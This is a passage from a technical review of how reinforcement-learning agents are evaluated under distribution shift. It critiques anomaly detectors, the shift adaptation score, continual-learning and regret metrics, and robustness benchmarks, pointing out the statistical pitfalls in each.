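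Their main results give the best AUC from several trials, which exaggerates performance here as it does for learning curves. For CartPole with a pole four times the normal length, the ensemble's best AUC was 0.993, but its average over five trials was 0.883. A rival method, MC DropConnect, had a best AUC of 0.987 and an average of 0.880. The averages were nearly equal, though the ensemble varied less. In Pendulum, all three methods averaged below 0.7. They also compared the methods only in altered environments where the trained agent failed, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the methods detect a mild shift before it does serious harm.

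### Different detectors for different shifts

More recent detectors need less computation, but none works best for every shift. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 794 statistics used by an earlier detector, DEXTER, with two. For each sensor, DEEDEE calculates the average of the last ten readings and how closely the latest reading resembles the others. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM, which learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.

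DEEDEE did well when the noise was correlated over time, as with a failing sensor. In 12 tests where such noise altered the observations, it beat DEXTER in six, tied in one and lost in five. Aljaafari and colleagues write that it beat PEDM in all 12, but their table has PEDM ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. In 20 tests of anomalies without that correlation, DEEDEE beat DEXTER in only three and lost in 12. With severe noise in the motor commands of Reacher, a robot-arm task, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.99 and DEEDEE 0.65. The two statistics are a good choice for detecting sensor faults on a small computer, but a weaker one for detecting a damaged motor.

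*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine anomalies in Lunar Lander, using one DQN agent. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, at 0.874, followed by a detector based on statistics of recent readings, at 0.839. The table compares their AUROC and average alarm delay for three anomalies. A delay of 334 steps means the alarm never went off.

| Anomaly | PEDM, AUROC | PEDM, delay | Recent-readings detector, AUROC | Recent-readings detector, delay |
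|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements suddenly larger | 0.927 | 297 | 0.899 | 27 |
| Movements gradually larger | 0.869 | 326 | 0.799 | 81 |
| Observations delayed | 0.697 | 323 | 0.533 | 73 |

PEDM was slow because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data. Such a threshold keeps false alarms rare, but most anomalous scores stay below it. A lower threshold would make PEDM faster but cause more false alarms, so the delays partly reflect how high each detector's threshold was. The other detector's delay of 73 steps for delayed observations is also unimpressive, because its AUROC of 0.533 means it could barely distinguish them from normal ones. Many of those alarms probably had little to do with the anomaly.

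Mittag and colleagues also tested the detectors on flights without anomalies, labelling the last two-thirds of each flight "anomalous". A sound detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but one that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge reached 0.812 because its anomaly scores rose towards the end of a flight. On real anomalies, its AUROC was 0.901 when they compared later steps with earlier ones, but only 0.539 when they compared each anomalous step with the same moment of a normal flight, which served as a control, as in a causal test.

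This could also affect older results. Danesh and Fern, like Aljaafari and colleagues, compared steps before and after the anomaly within each run. If a detector's scores rise during normal runs, that comparison exaggerates how well it detects anomalies. The effect may be small for a robot that runs steadily and larger for tasks with a clear beginning and end. Rerunning the detectors on normal runs would measure it.

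Mittag and colleagues' near-perfect results for noisy sensors are also limited because they added the noise to recordings of finished flights, so the agent never reacted to it. In a real flight, the agent would act on the faulty readings, which would change the whole trajectory. Their tests of changes to the engines and dynamics were more realistic because they ran the agent with the fault present. The best AUROC in those tests ranged from 0.636 to 0.927.

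### Keeping the threshold up to date

An alarm threshold set on old data can become outdated when conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a robot monitor that keeps learning after installation but doesn't change the robot's policy. In simulation, it gave false alarms in 8 to 9 percent of successful episodes, close to its target of 10 percent, while the rate for an earlier monitor with fixed limits ranged from 8 to 23 percent. In 48 percent of failing episodes on one set of tasks, the new monitor raised the alarm before the shortest time in which the robot had ever completed the task, compared with 39 percent for a version that didn't keep learning.

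The new monitor's false-alarm rate rose to between 19 and 37 percent when several changes occurred together and failures became common. Continued learning therefore helps with changes the monitor can adapt to, but the monitor's false-alarm rate was least reliable when an operator would need it most.

The tests on real robots had too little data to check the false-alarm rate, because only five runs were available for setting the threshold. If all the runs come from the same distribution, the next normal run has a one in six chance of scoring higher than all five, so even a threshold set at the highest score would give false alarms about 17 percent of the time. An operator needs at least nine normal runs to lower that rate to 10 percent this way, and at least 99 to lower it to 1 percent. For a heating controller with one-day episodes, 99 runs take more than three months, and all of those days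 have to be normal.

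## Scoring recovery when the agent keeps learning

When an alarm goes off, a landlord can replace the heating controller or let it keep learning in the changed house. Judging a controller that keeps learning takes more than one number. A single average score is enough for a frozen agent without memory if the new conditions stay the same. But a learning agent may do badly for a week and then match its old performance, so its score depends on when the experimenter measures it.

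An agent's initial drop in performance is a poor predictor of its recovery. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tests 20 models that carry experience from task to task while their environments change, and reports that similar initial drops were followed by different recoveries. The groups it compares also contain different environments, so the type of change alone may not explain the differences in recovery.

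Learning can also make an agent worse at its task, as when it learns from changed rewards. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent that keeps learning has no separate test phase after training. They propose evaluating how the agent behaves in response to its experience instead of evaluating a finished policy.

### The parts of the shift adaptation score

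Wibowo and colleagues describe recovery with several quantities and combine most of them into a shift adaptation score (SAS). They first rescale performance $M_t$ in episode $t$, such as a return or a success rate, using fixed bounds that apply to every algorithm:

$$Z_t = \frac{M_t - M_{\text{low}}}{M_{\text{high}} - M_{\text{low}}}$$

On a scale from −1,000 to 0, for example, a return of −100 becomes 0.9. The experimenter also chooses a recovery target and the lengths of two windows, $H_{\text{pre}}$ before the shift and $H_{\text{post}}$ after it. If the last episode before the shift is $t_s$, the quantities are:

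- Performance before and after, $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$: the averages of $Z_t$ over the two windows.
- Immediate impact, $Z_{t_s+1} - Z_{t_s}$: the change in the first episode after the shift, before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions.
- Minimum, $Z_{\min}$: the lowest value in the window after the shift.
- Recovery time, $T_{\text{rec}}$: the time from the shift until performance reaches the target, counting only values at or after the minimum. It is 0 if performance never fell below $Z_{\text{pre}}$ or never fell below the target. It is $H_{\text{post}}$ if the agent needed to recover and didn't reach the target.
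- Endpoint, $Z_{\text{end}}$: the last value in the window.
- Recovery gain, $\Delta_{\text{rec}} = Z_{\text{end}} - Z_{\min}$.

The next step moves the average after the shift part of the way back towards the average before it:

$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} - \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{post}} - Z_{\text{pre}})$$

The score is then

$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{post}}}\,(1 - \Delta_{\text{rec}})(1 - Z_{\text{end}})}$$

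The numerator is high only if the agent did well both on average and at the end. The denominator penalises slow recovery, but the penalty disappears if the agent did not need to recover or finished at 1. The score lies between 0 and 1 and excludes the immediate impact, which Wibowo and colleagues report separately.

### Five shifts in a grid

To test the score, Wibowo and colleagues trained DQN, A2C and PPO in the 30-by-30 grid described earlier. Each run lasted 400 episodes. After episode 250 they changed one of the five sources of shift, and the agents went on learning. They ran each algorithm five times under each shift, and also did runs without a shift. They measured the success rate over the latest 50 episodes, which remains comparable when the reward changes. The score used windows of 50 episodes before the shift and 150 after it, and a target of 0.90.

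| Shift | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation (view displaced by one cell) | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Dynamics (obstacles start to move) | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Initial state (agent starts on another side) | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Policy implementation (rounded outputs) | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Reward (new values for moves, obstacles and target) | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

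No algorithm scored highest under all five shifts. DQN had its best result with moving obstacles, where PPO had its worst. With the displaced view, PPO came first and DQN last.

For DQN with moving obstacles, the averages over the five runs were 0.844 for $Z_{\text{final}}$, 0.912 for the endpoint, 0.252 for the recovery gain and 91 episodes for the recovery time. Putting them into the formula gives

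$$\frac{\sqrt{0.844 \times 0.912}}{1 + \frac{91}{150}\,(1 - 0.252)(1 - 0.912)} = \frac{0.877}{1.040} \approx 0.84$$

To three decimals this is 0.844, slightly above the published 0.837. Wibowo and colleagues scored each run and then averaged the scores, which gives a different answer from scoring the averages because the formula isn't linear. Suppose two runs have no time penalty. One has a $Z_{\text{final}}$ of 1 and an endpoint of 0.64, and the other has these values swapped. Each run scores 0.80, but $Z_{\text{final}}$ and the endpoint both average 0.82 across the runs, and scoring those averages would give 0.82.

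The two methods would agree if all five runs were identical, so a large gap between them is a sign that the runs varied. For PPO with a displaced view, the score calculated from the averages is 0.78, and the published score is 0.73.

DQN's response to the new rewards is an example of damage through learning. The change had no immediate impact, as expected, because the policy can't observe it, but DQN's average success rate over the next 150 episodes was 21 percentage points lower than before. DQN reuses stored experience, so for a while it may have been learning from a mixture of old and new rewards.

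### Comparing recovery with runs that had no shift

The score compares each agent with its own past, so it can understate the damage from a shift if the agent was still improving. DQN's success rate over all 400 episodes averaged 0.687 without a shift and 0.616 with moving obstacles. The first 250 episodes were the same in both cases, so the average over the last 150 fell by 0.071 × 400/150, or about 0.19. The before-and-after comparison gives a loss of only 0.15, because DQN would have improved from about 0.96 to 0.99 without the shift.

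For PPO, the two comparisons can have opposite signs. PPO's average success rate rose from 0.73 to 0.81 after its outputs were rounded, but it stayed below that of the PPO runs without rounding. A before-and-after comparison therefore shows a gain even though the shift did harm. Wibowo and colleagues' charts include the score of the runs without a shift, and an algorithm's distance from that score is better evidence of harm than its raw score.

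### What the 50-episode average does to the results

Every published immediate impact lies between −0.020 and 0.004. These values are small because of the moving average, so they don't show that the shifts did little harm at first. Each new episode replaces one of the 50 in the average, so it can change a run's success rate by at most 1/50, or 0.02. With five runs, the mean impact has to be a multiple of 0.004, and all 15 published values are.

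DQN's impact of −0.020 when its starting side changed is therefore the largest fall possible. In all five runs, the first episode after the shift failed and replaced a success. The agents had been succeeding about 96 percent of the time, so five failures out of five would be very unlikely by chance. In the table of results, this looks like a loss of 2 percentage points.

A better test would copy each agent's weights at episode 250 and run the frozen copies through a few hundred shifted episodes. The originals could keep learning separately. This would properly measure the shift's immediate impact and provide a baseline for how much later learning helped.

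The moving average affects the other quantities too. For 49 episodes after the shift, it still includes results from before the shift. These older results make up about 16 percent of the weight in $Z_{\text{post}}$, so a DQN agent that never succeeded again would still get an average of about 0.16.

The moving average also makes recovery look slower than it is. Suppose an agent fails in the first 50 episodes after the shift and succeeds in every one after that. Its moving average reaches 0.90 only at episode 95, after 45 successes. This lag affects the endpoint less, because the endpoint is the success rate over the last 50 episodes.

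### Higher scores for bigger falls

Among agents that perform equally well after a shift, the score is higher for those that did better beforehand, and so had further to fall:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the shift | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Average after the shift | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Endpoint | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recovery time | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| $Z_{\text{final}}$ | 0.65 | 0.52 |
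| Score | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Agent A lost 45 percentage points and Agent B lost 5, yet A gets the higher score. Wibowo and colleagues state that a higher average before the shift raises the score, and present $Z_{\text{final}}$ as combined performance before and after. Combined performance is a reasonable goal for an agent over its whole life, but it is a poor measure of adaptation. The ranking rule of Fujimoto and colleagues has the opposite bias, since it favours agents that performed poorly before the shift.

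A lower minimum can also raise the score. If Agent A's minimum had been 0.20, with the same average and endpoint, its recovery gain would have doubled and its score would have risen from 0.47 to 0.50. In practice, a lower minimum usually reduces the average too, which limits this effect.

In the grid, the adjustment helps DQN most, because DQN averaged 0.96 before the shift, compared with 0.81 for A2C and 0.73 for PPO. But replacing $Z_{\text{final}}$ with the plain average after the shift, and using the published averages for everything else, doesn't change which algorithm ranks first under any of the five shifts.

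### Targets, windows and five runs

A2C and PPO both averaged below the 0.90 target before the shift. Suppose a run has a success rate of 0.80 before the shift, dips to 0.78 and then climbs to 0.85. It now exceeds its old success rate, but the formula gives it the maximum recovery time because it never reached 0.90.

Average recovery times are also easy to misread. PPO's average under rounding was 30 episodes, the shortest in the experiment. One run at the limit of 150 and four runs at 0 would produce exactly that average, and in that case no agent took 30 episodes to recover. Several other averages are exactly 60 or 90, which could come from two or three runs at the limit with the rest at 0. It would be clearer to report the share of runs that reached the target and the recovery times for those runs alone.

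An alternative is to time how long an agent takes to get back to its own earlier performance, but this sets a lower bar for weaker agents. *Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used this measure for agents that trained through abrupt changes. PPO recovered sooner than SAC on five of six simulated robot tasks in Isaac Gym, but the area under its return curve over all of training was 24 percent smaller than SAC's. PPO's curve was also lower in runs without any change, so it had less performance to regain.

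Wang and colleagues also compare the area under the return curve with the area in an unshifted run:

$$\text{drop ratio} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{shifted}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{steady}}}$$

The drop ratio has the control group that the SAS lacks, but it can hide an improvement. Their method makes an agent explore more when its predictions of return become less accurate. On five MuJoCo robot tasks with abrupt changes, it raised SAC's area from 0.67 to 0.87, where 1 is the area for ordinary SAC without changes. The drop ratio fell only from 0.33 to 0.30, because the method also raised the area without changes to 1.24.

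The choice of target matters less for agents that finish well. With moving obstacles, DQN scores higher than PPO whatever the target, and its score also changes less. Raising the recovery time from 0 to the full 150 episodes lowers DQN's calculated score from 0.88 to 0.82 and PPO's from 0.48 to 0.31.

The length of the window could change more of the results. DQN coped well with rounded outputs at first and got worse later, so its average over the window was 0.87 but its endpoint was 0.77. A shorter window would probably have given it a better score. Wibowo and colleagues suggest the first 70 percent of the period after the shift as an example window, but in the grid they used the whole period. Reporting scores for several window lengths would show which rankings depend on the length.

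The paper acknowledges that scores vary widely across the five runs and that several differences between algorithms are small by comparison. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.15, the 95 percent confidence interval for a difference between two algorithms would be about ±0.22. DQN's lead of 0.45 over PPO with moving obstacles would be clear, and so would A2C's lead of 0.27 over DQN when the starting side changes. These two differences would be enough to support the main conclusion that the ranking depends on the shift. Most of the other places in the ranking would be uncertain, and the three scores for rounded outputs, which span only 0.04, would be practically tied.

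### Reporting the parts separately

Other researchers measure the parts of recovery separately. *NovGrid* (2022), a grid world for testing how agents respond to unexpected changes, measures performance before any adaptation, performance after one episode, the number of steps needed to converge, and the final level of performance. Its baseline agent did barely better than a random one immediately after a change and needed about 300,000 more steps to converge, at a lower reward than before. *NovelGym* (2024) uses similar measures and also compares how long the agent takes to complete the task before the change and after adapting to it.

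Reporting separate numbers avoids arbitrary weights, but readers still have to check how each paper defines its metrics. *NovGrid* defines "resilience" as how much better the agent trained before the change performs than a random agent in the changed environment, so a high value is good. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), which uses the same software, defines resilience as the drop from the agent's best earlier performance, so a high value is bad.

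### When the old conditions return

The obstacles in the grid never stop moving again, so the experiment can't show whether DQN still knew how to handle stationary ones. A heating controller has the same problem every year, when it adapts to summer and then faces another winter. Continual reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn a series of tasks without starting afresh, has measures for this. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write $p_{i,j}$ for performance on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$. With $N$ tasks in all, forgetting of task $i$ is

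$$F_i = \max(p_{i,i} - p_{N,i},\, 0)$$

If a controller scores 0.9 in winter conditions at the end of winter and 0.6 in the same conditions after learning all summer, its forgetting is 0.3.

Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks help with a new one. It compares the average performance during training on task $i$, $A_i$, with that of an agent that trains on this task alone, $A_i^{b}$:

$$\mathrm{FT}_i = \frac{A_i - A_i^{b}}{1 - A_i^{b}}$$

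Suppose a controller that starts from scratch averages 0.6 over its first winter in a house, and one that has already learned in another house averages 0.8. The forward transfer is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the earlier experience closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1.

Like a loss in points, forgetting depends on how much the agent had to lose. The signed version, backward transfer, is $p_{N,i} - p_{i,i}$ averaged over the earlier tasks, and a negative value means the agent got worse at them. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) compares ten methods on five grid tasks that each came up twice, with 20 runs per method. In one ordering of the tasks, the paper's own method had an average success rate of 0.93 and a backward transfer of −0.67. A method that keeps the network close to its initial weights had 0.22 and −0.14. This second method had learned little that it could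 forget, so its smaller loss doesn't show that it retains skills better. Readers can tell because the paper reports success rates alongside backward transfer.

### Comparing the agent with the best policy available

If moving obstacles limited even the best policy to a success rate of 0.85, no algorithm could reach a target of 0.90. Dynamic regret avoids this problem, as the regret behind CHIRPs does, by comparing the agent with the best policy, in this case the best for each episode's conditions. In the notation used here, with $M_n$ for the environment in episode $n$, $\pi_n$ for the agent's policy and $\pi_n^{*}$ for the best one, the definition that Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) give in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* is

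$$R_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\,J_{M_n}(\pi_n^{*}) - J_{M_n}(\pi_n)\,\big]$$

Static regret compares the agent with the best fixed policy over the whole run. Iten and colleagues consider it inappropriate when the best policy changes. For example, if a landlord insulates a house in January, the best heating policy may change. A controller could match the best fixed policy over the whole period and still heat the house badly both before and after the work.

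Keeping too much old data can prevent recovery. When an agent plans with a learned model of its environment, fitting that model to all past data can leave it biased towards the old conditions, and its uncertainty estimate may not reveal the error. In a test with a pendulum whose motor suddenly weakened, agents that periodically cleared their data or kept only recent episodes recovered, while an agent that kept everything did not.

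Finding the best policy for every set of conditions may be possible in a small simulator, but a landlord can't do it for a real house.

Bowling and Elelimy propose a measure that doesn't require knowing the best policy. For each point in the agent's history, they calculate how much more reward the agent would have earned over the following period by changing its policy in a specified way, such as switching to one fixed policy. The average of these differences is the agent's deviation regret for that change. If this regret approaches zero for every change on a chosen list, the agent is adapting well by this standard.

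They concede that deviation regret can't rank agents, because each agent is judged in the situations its own actions produced. A controller that has let the walls go cold may act as well as possible from then on and have no regret, while one that keeps the house warm but wastes a little energy has some. They suggest that researchers may still have to compare expected returns for leaderboards.

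## Comparing algorithms across many shifts and worst cases

A leaderboard for robustness needs to cover more than one shift, because the ranking of algorithms can change between shifts. A robustness suite is a fixed collection of tasks and shifts with a scoring rule. RRLS, a suite from 2024, has six simulated robot tasks and changes only the environment. Chen and colleagues released a much broader suite in October 2026 with their library RobustRLlib. It includes 17 algorithms designed for robustness, six standard ones, and 273 test configurations, each specifying a task and a shift. The main comparison uses 220 of these configurations, another 44 test different sources of shift on Hopper, and the remaining nine test combined shifts.

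### From 220,000 episodes to one score

The main comparison covers 20 algorithms. Eight learn online by interacting with a simulator, and 12 learn offline from logs. Each group has six tasks. Chen and colleagues trained five agents per algorithm and task, froze them, and ran each for 20 episodes under every shift, for a total of 600 trained agents and about 220,000 episodes.

Raw returns can't be averaged across tasks, since a good return is in the thousands for HalfCheetah and at most zero for an arm that reaches for a point. The suite therefore rescales the average return $\bar{R}$ on each task:

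$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

On Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is the return of a random policy (−20) and $R_{\max}$ that of an expert (3,234), so a return of 1,607 scores 50. The suite averages the scores for each factor, such as all the changes to gravity, then the factors within a task, and finally the tasks, with equal weight.

The order of averaging affects the weights. Hopper has 24 online configurations across three factors, while the reaching arm has eight across two, so each of the arm's configurations counts three times as much as one of Hopper's. The three walking and running robots make up half of the online score, but would make up 65 percent if every configuration counted equally.

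The choice of reference returns can also change which algorithm ranks higher. A score of 100 means expert performance on HalfCheetah and the highest possible reward for the reaching arm. On Lunar Lander it means only the unshifted return of IQL (implicit Q-learning), one of the algorithms in the comparison. Suppose algorithm A leads B by 12 points on one task and trails by 10 on another, so A is ahead overall. If a higher top reference had made the first task's range 50% wider, A's lead there would be 8 points and B would be ahead overall, even though both algorithms' agents behaved the same.

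### Where the robust algorithms' lead comes from

On average, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest of the four severity levels, Q1, and 5.1 points more at the harshest, Q4. Both groups got worse as the shifts grew, so the smaller lead in points isn't necessarily smaller in percentage terms. For example, if the standard algorithms' average score fell from 60 to 30, the robust ones would be about 17 percent ahead at both levels.

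The lead is mainly evidence about performance under altered physics. Of the 220 configurations, 212 change quantities such as gravity, friction, body shape or motor strength, eight interfere with the agent's actions, and none change what the agent observes.

The size of the lead also depends on what an algorithm is compared with. Most robust algorithms modify a standard one, so a strong score may come from the standard algorithm rather than the modification. Chen and colleagues therefore report two gains for each type of algorithm, one over each algorithm's own base and one over the average of all six standard algorithms. The table gives both in points, with 95 percent intervals for the first.

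| What the algorithm changes | Gain over its own base | Algorithms with a matched base | Gain over the standard average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule, online | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 | 9.5 |
| Training environment, online | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 | 9.6 |
| Learning rule, offline | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 | 2.9 |
| Training data, offline | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 | 7.6 |
| Data from a generative model, offline | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 | 9.8 |

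All three algorithms in the last row build on IQL, and about three-quarters of their apparent gain disappears when they are compared with IQL itself. The average gain, weighted by the number of algorithms, is about 4 points over an algorithm's own base and about 8 over the standard average. The 4-point figure is the better estimate of what the robustness methods add.

Even the smaller figure may be too high for the online algorithms. Two of the three in the first row, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, their base, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it, which makes the two results comparable. But neither result separates the effect of the method from the effect of the extra training. Running PPO for 5 million steps would separate them.

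All 24 online configurations on Hopper use the same five agents per algorithm, so one bad training run lowers all 24 of that algorithm's results. The intervals account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of tasks, and other algorithms might do better on other robots.

### Had the agents already met the test shifts?

Domain randomisation is one way to prepare an agent for altered physics. It draws new physical parameters for each training episode. The suite's online version is DR-SAC, the variant of SAC described earlier. On three robots, its training range only just includes the Q1 tests, and the harsher tests lie outside it. The tests on two other tasks also lie outside the training range. In a maze, for instance, DR-SAC trained with friction of up to 7.5 newtons, and the tests use 10 to 40.

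Familiarity therefore raises DR-SAC's own score at Q1 but explains little of the 10.3-point lead. DR-SAC is one of 14 robust algorithms, so even a 30-point advantage would raise their average by only about 2 points.

The problem is larger in the suite's tests of advanced robots, where three of the five algorithms trained on varied physics and two did not. For the simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, Chen and colleagues list 31 conditions. Two have no shift, six lie inside the reference ranges for training, 18 lie at the edges of those ranges, and five lie beyond them. The G1's performance score uses only the five beyond the ranges. Its safety score, the share of episodes in which it stays up, uses delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, of which 20 to 60 fall within the listed training range. The tests with a drawer-opening arm are better evidence of extrapolation, because all 14 shifted conditions lie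 outside the training ranges.

A test can also combine new tasks with familiar kinds of shift. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot policies trained largely on recorded demonstrations rather than by RL. It gave one of them, π0.5, extra training on eight tasks with ten demonstrations each, then tested it on other tasks, apparently with the same kinds of shift as in the extra training. Average success across five kinds of shift rose from 48 to 70 percent. More than two-thirds of the gain came from one kind, an obstacle in the robot's path, for which success rose from 20 to 96 percent. With a miscalibrated camera, success rose only from 8 to 21 percent.

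### High averages that contain a zero

The same benchmark has 22 static shifts in six categories. Static shifts are in place before an episode begins. The table shows success rates in percent for five of the policies.

| Policy | No shift | Average over static shifts | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 0.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 4.2 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 35.7 |
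| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 0.8 |
| X-VLA | 95.0 | 61.2 | 42.1 |

MolmoAct2 has the highest average success rate of all 17 policies but never succeeds in its worst category, which contains a single shift in how the robot carries out commands. X-VLA succeeds in 72 percent of episodes under that shift and has the highest worst-category success rate of the 17. The average isn't useful to a buyer without the separate category results, because MolmoAct2's failure matters only if the buyer's robot might encounter that shift.

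Averages over sources of shift have the same weakness. When Gu and colleagues added noise to HalfCheetah, PPO scored 901 with noisy observations and 3,790 with noisy actions, so the average of about 2,350 is far from both scores.

Counting their test of reward noise as a third shift would make PPO's average "robustness" even stranger, raising it for a reason unrelated to coping with a changed environment. Agents trained with noisy rewards and then run without noise scored 6,812 and 6,351, more than the 5,751 of the agent that had clean rewards throughout. Noise in training may help, but these are different trained agents, so chance variation between training runs could also explain the gap.

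Some failures don't appear in the main score. In the drawer task, the algorithm DR-PPO matched the 99.6 percent success rate of SPiDR-PPO, which is designed for safety as well as robustness. But SPiDR-PPO kept the strain on the arm's joints within the set limit in 84 percent of episodes, while DR-PPO never did.

### Rankings that depend on the shift

RL-ViGen, a 2023 suite, tests agents that learn from images. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed its results and found that no algorithm held up best under every change. With a simulated robot hand, PIE-G succeeded in 60 percent of attempts after a large change in colours, and SGQN in 32 percent. After a large change in camera view, PIE-G succeeded in 16 percent and SGQN in 51 percent.

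In CARLA, a driving simulator, the average and worst-case results conflict. The table gives returns for four of the seven algorithms. Wibowo and colleagues read the training returns off published curves, so those values are approximate.

| Algorithm | Training | Easy weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | New road layouts | Average of the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 92 | 90 | 63 | 45 | 13 | 53 |
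| SVEA | 90 | 98 | 65 | 22 | 3 | 47 |
| PIE-G | 90 | 57 | 58 | 22 | 12 | 37 |
| DrQ | 38 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 | 23 |

Wibowo and colleagues point out that DrQ's worst relative loss, 58 percent, is the smallest of any algorithm's. Its worst return is also the highest, at 16 against SRM's 13, but that difference could easily be noise. Choosing DrQ on that basis means giving up more than half of SRM's average return. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, SRM is the better choice unless new road layouts make up more than 93 percent of the driving.

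Chen and colleagues conclude from 44 tests on Hopper that the shift a method is designed for doesn't fully predict where it does best. Among the online algorithms, DR-SAC, which targets dynamics, led under changed dynamics and delayed actions, while ATLA-SA-PPO, which targets observations, led under changed observations and actions. Each led on the shift it targets and one other, so the online results match the methods' purposes more closely than this conclusion suggests. The offline leaders followed no such pattern, and all of these tests use one robot.

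A single policy can also be robust to one source of shift and fragile to another. The battery-inserting robot kept 0.95 of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but 0.33 under the strongest blurring of its camera images. These figures come from one model that learned from demonstrations, and they depend on how much the experimenters changed gravity and blur. The experimenters measured command delay and command error on the real robot and found 83 milliseconds and 0.020 radians. Both values fall at level Q2, so a user can see which levels of these two shifts are realistic. Similar measurements for gravity and blur would make 0.95 and 0.33 easier to compare.

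### Several shifts at once

Real faults often occur together. Chen and colleagues tested algorithms on Hopper under combined changes to friction, mass and motor strength, plus pushes, motor noise and delays, all based on a humanoid robot project. They did the same with an arm that pushes an object. The strongest online and offline algorithms from their earlier tests, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, both scored less than half their normal level on the combined shifts.

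On Hopper, delays alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, and combining the shifts did more harm than any one of them, so the combined loss must be well over half. This doesn't show that the shifts make each other worse. If delays leave a third of the score and altered physics leaves 30 percent, two effects that multiply would leave 10 percent, and only a score below that would suggest an interaction.

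The pushing arm needs a different comparison because some of its altered versions may be almost impossible to move. Its parts could weigh from 0.03 to 32 times their normal amount, and damping in its joints could rise 1,800-fold. A policy trained on these altered arms would show how much of the lost score any controller could recover.

The results in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* seem to show a strong interaction between shifts. The policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 70 percent of episodes under one shift and 94 percent under another. If the failures were independent, it would succeed in about 66 percent of episodes under both shifts together, but it succeeded in only 12.5 percent. The success rates of four other policies collapsed in the same way, and two other combinations of shifts gave similar results.

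A score of 12.5 percent is suspicious, though, because the test has eight tasks, and a policy that always succeeds at one and always fails at the other seven would score exactly that. All 15 results lie between 9.2 and 12.9 percent, and five policies with different designs would be unlikely to get the same score by chance. The combined shifts may have made seven tasks impossible for any robot, in which case the result can't be used to judge the policies. Success rates for each task would show whether the policies fit this pattern, and a person steering the robot by hand could check whether the tasks are still possible.

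The benchmark also has 20 shifts that occur in the middle of an episode. These reduced success by an average of 26.5 percentage points across the 17 policies, compared with about 32 for the static shifts. The effect of timing depended on the type of shift. LingBot-VA succeeded in 57 percent of episodes when an object's target location was changed from the start, but in only 29 percent when the target moved during the episode. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6 percent of episodes when the change was present from the start and 61 percent when it happened during the episode. A late camera change leaves the robot some time with a familiar view, whereas a target that moves late can ruin a movement already under way.

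### The robust objective

Much of the theory of robust RL ignores averages and asks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \inf_{M \in \mathcal{M}} J_M(\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of environments the policy might face, and $\inf$ is the lowest expected return across that set (or the greatest lower bound, if no environment reaches it).

Suppose heating controller A scores −20 in sound houses and −80 in leaking ones, and controller B scores −35 and −50. B is better under the robust objective because its worst score is higher. If one house in ten leaks, A has the better average, −26 against −36.5. A landlord with hundreds of houses may want A, while the owner of one house with frail tenants may want B.

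The answer depends heavily on $\mathcal{M}$. If the set includes a house without a roof, every controller performs worst in that house, so the objective favors controllers that handle it better, even if they do worse in houses with ordinary leaks.

A suite tests only a finite list of environments $\mathcal{T}$ from the set, and the lowest return on the list can't be lower than the lowest in the whole set:

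$$\min_{M \in \mathcal{T}} J_M(\pi) \;\ge\; \inf_{M \in \mathcal{M}} J_M(\pi)$$

The worst result on the list is therefore an upper bound on worst-case performance. Testing more shifts can disprove a claim of robustness but can't prove it, no matter how many the algorithm handles well. The bound also doesn't show which of two algorithms has the better worst case. If A's worst test score is 50 and B's is 40, A may still score 10 on an untested shift.

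Sampling error has the opposite effect, because the lowest of many noisy averages tends to be too low, just as the best of many tuned settings looks too good. If an agent's true score were 50 under all of 110 shifts and each estimate had an independent standard error of 3, the lowest estimate would be about 42. Retesting the apparent worst case with new seeds corrects this bias.

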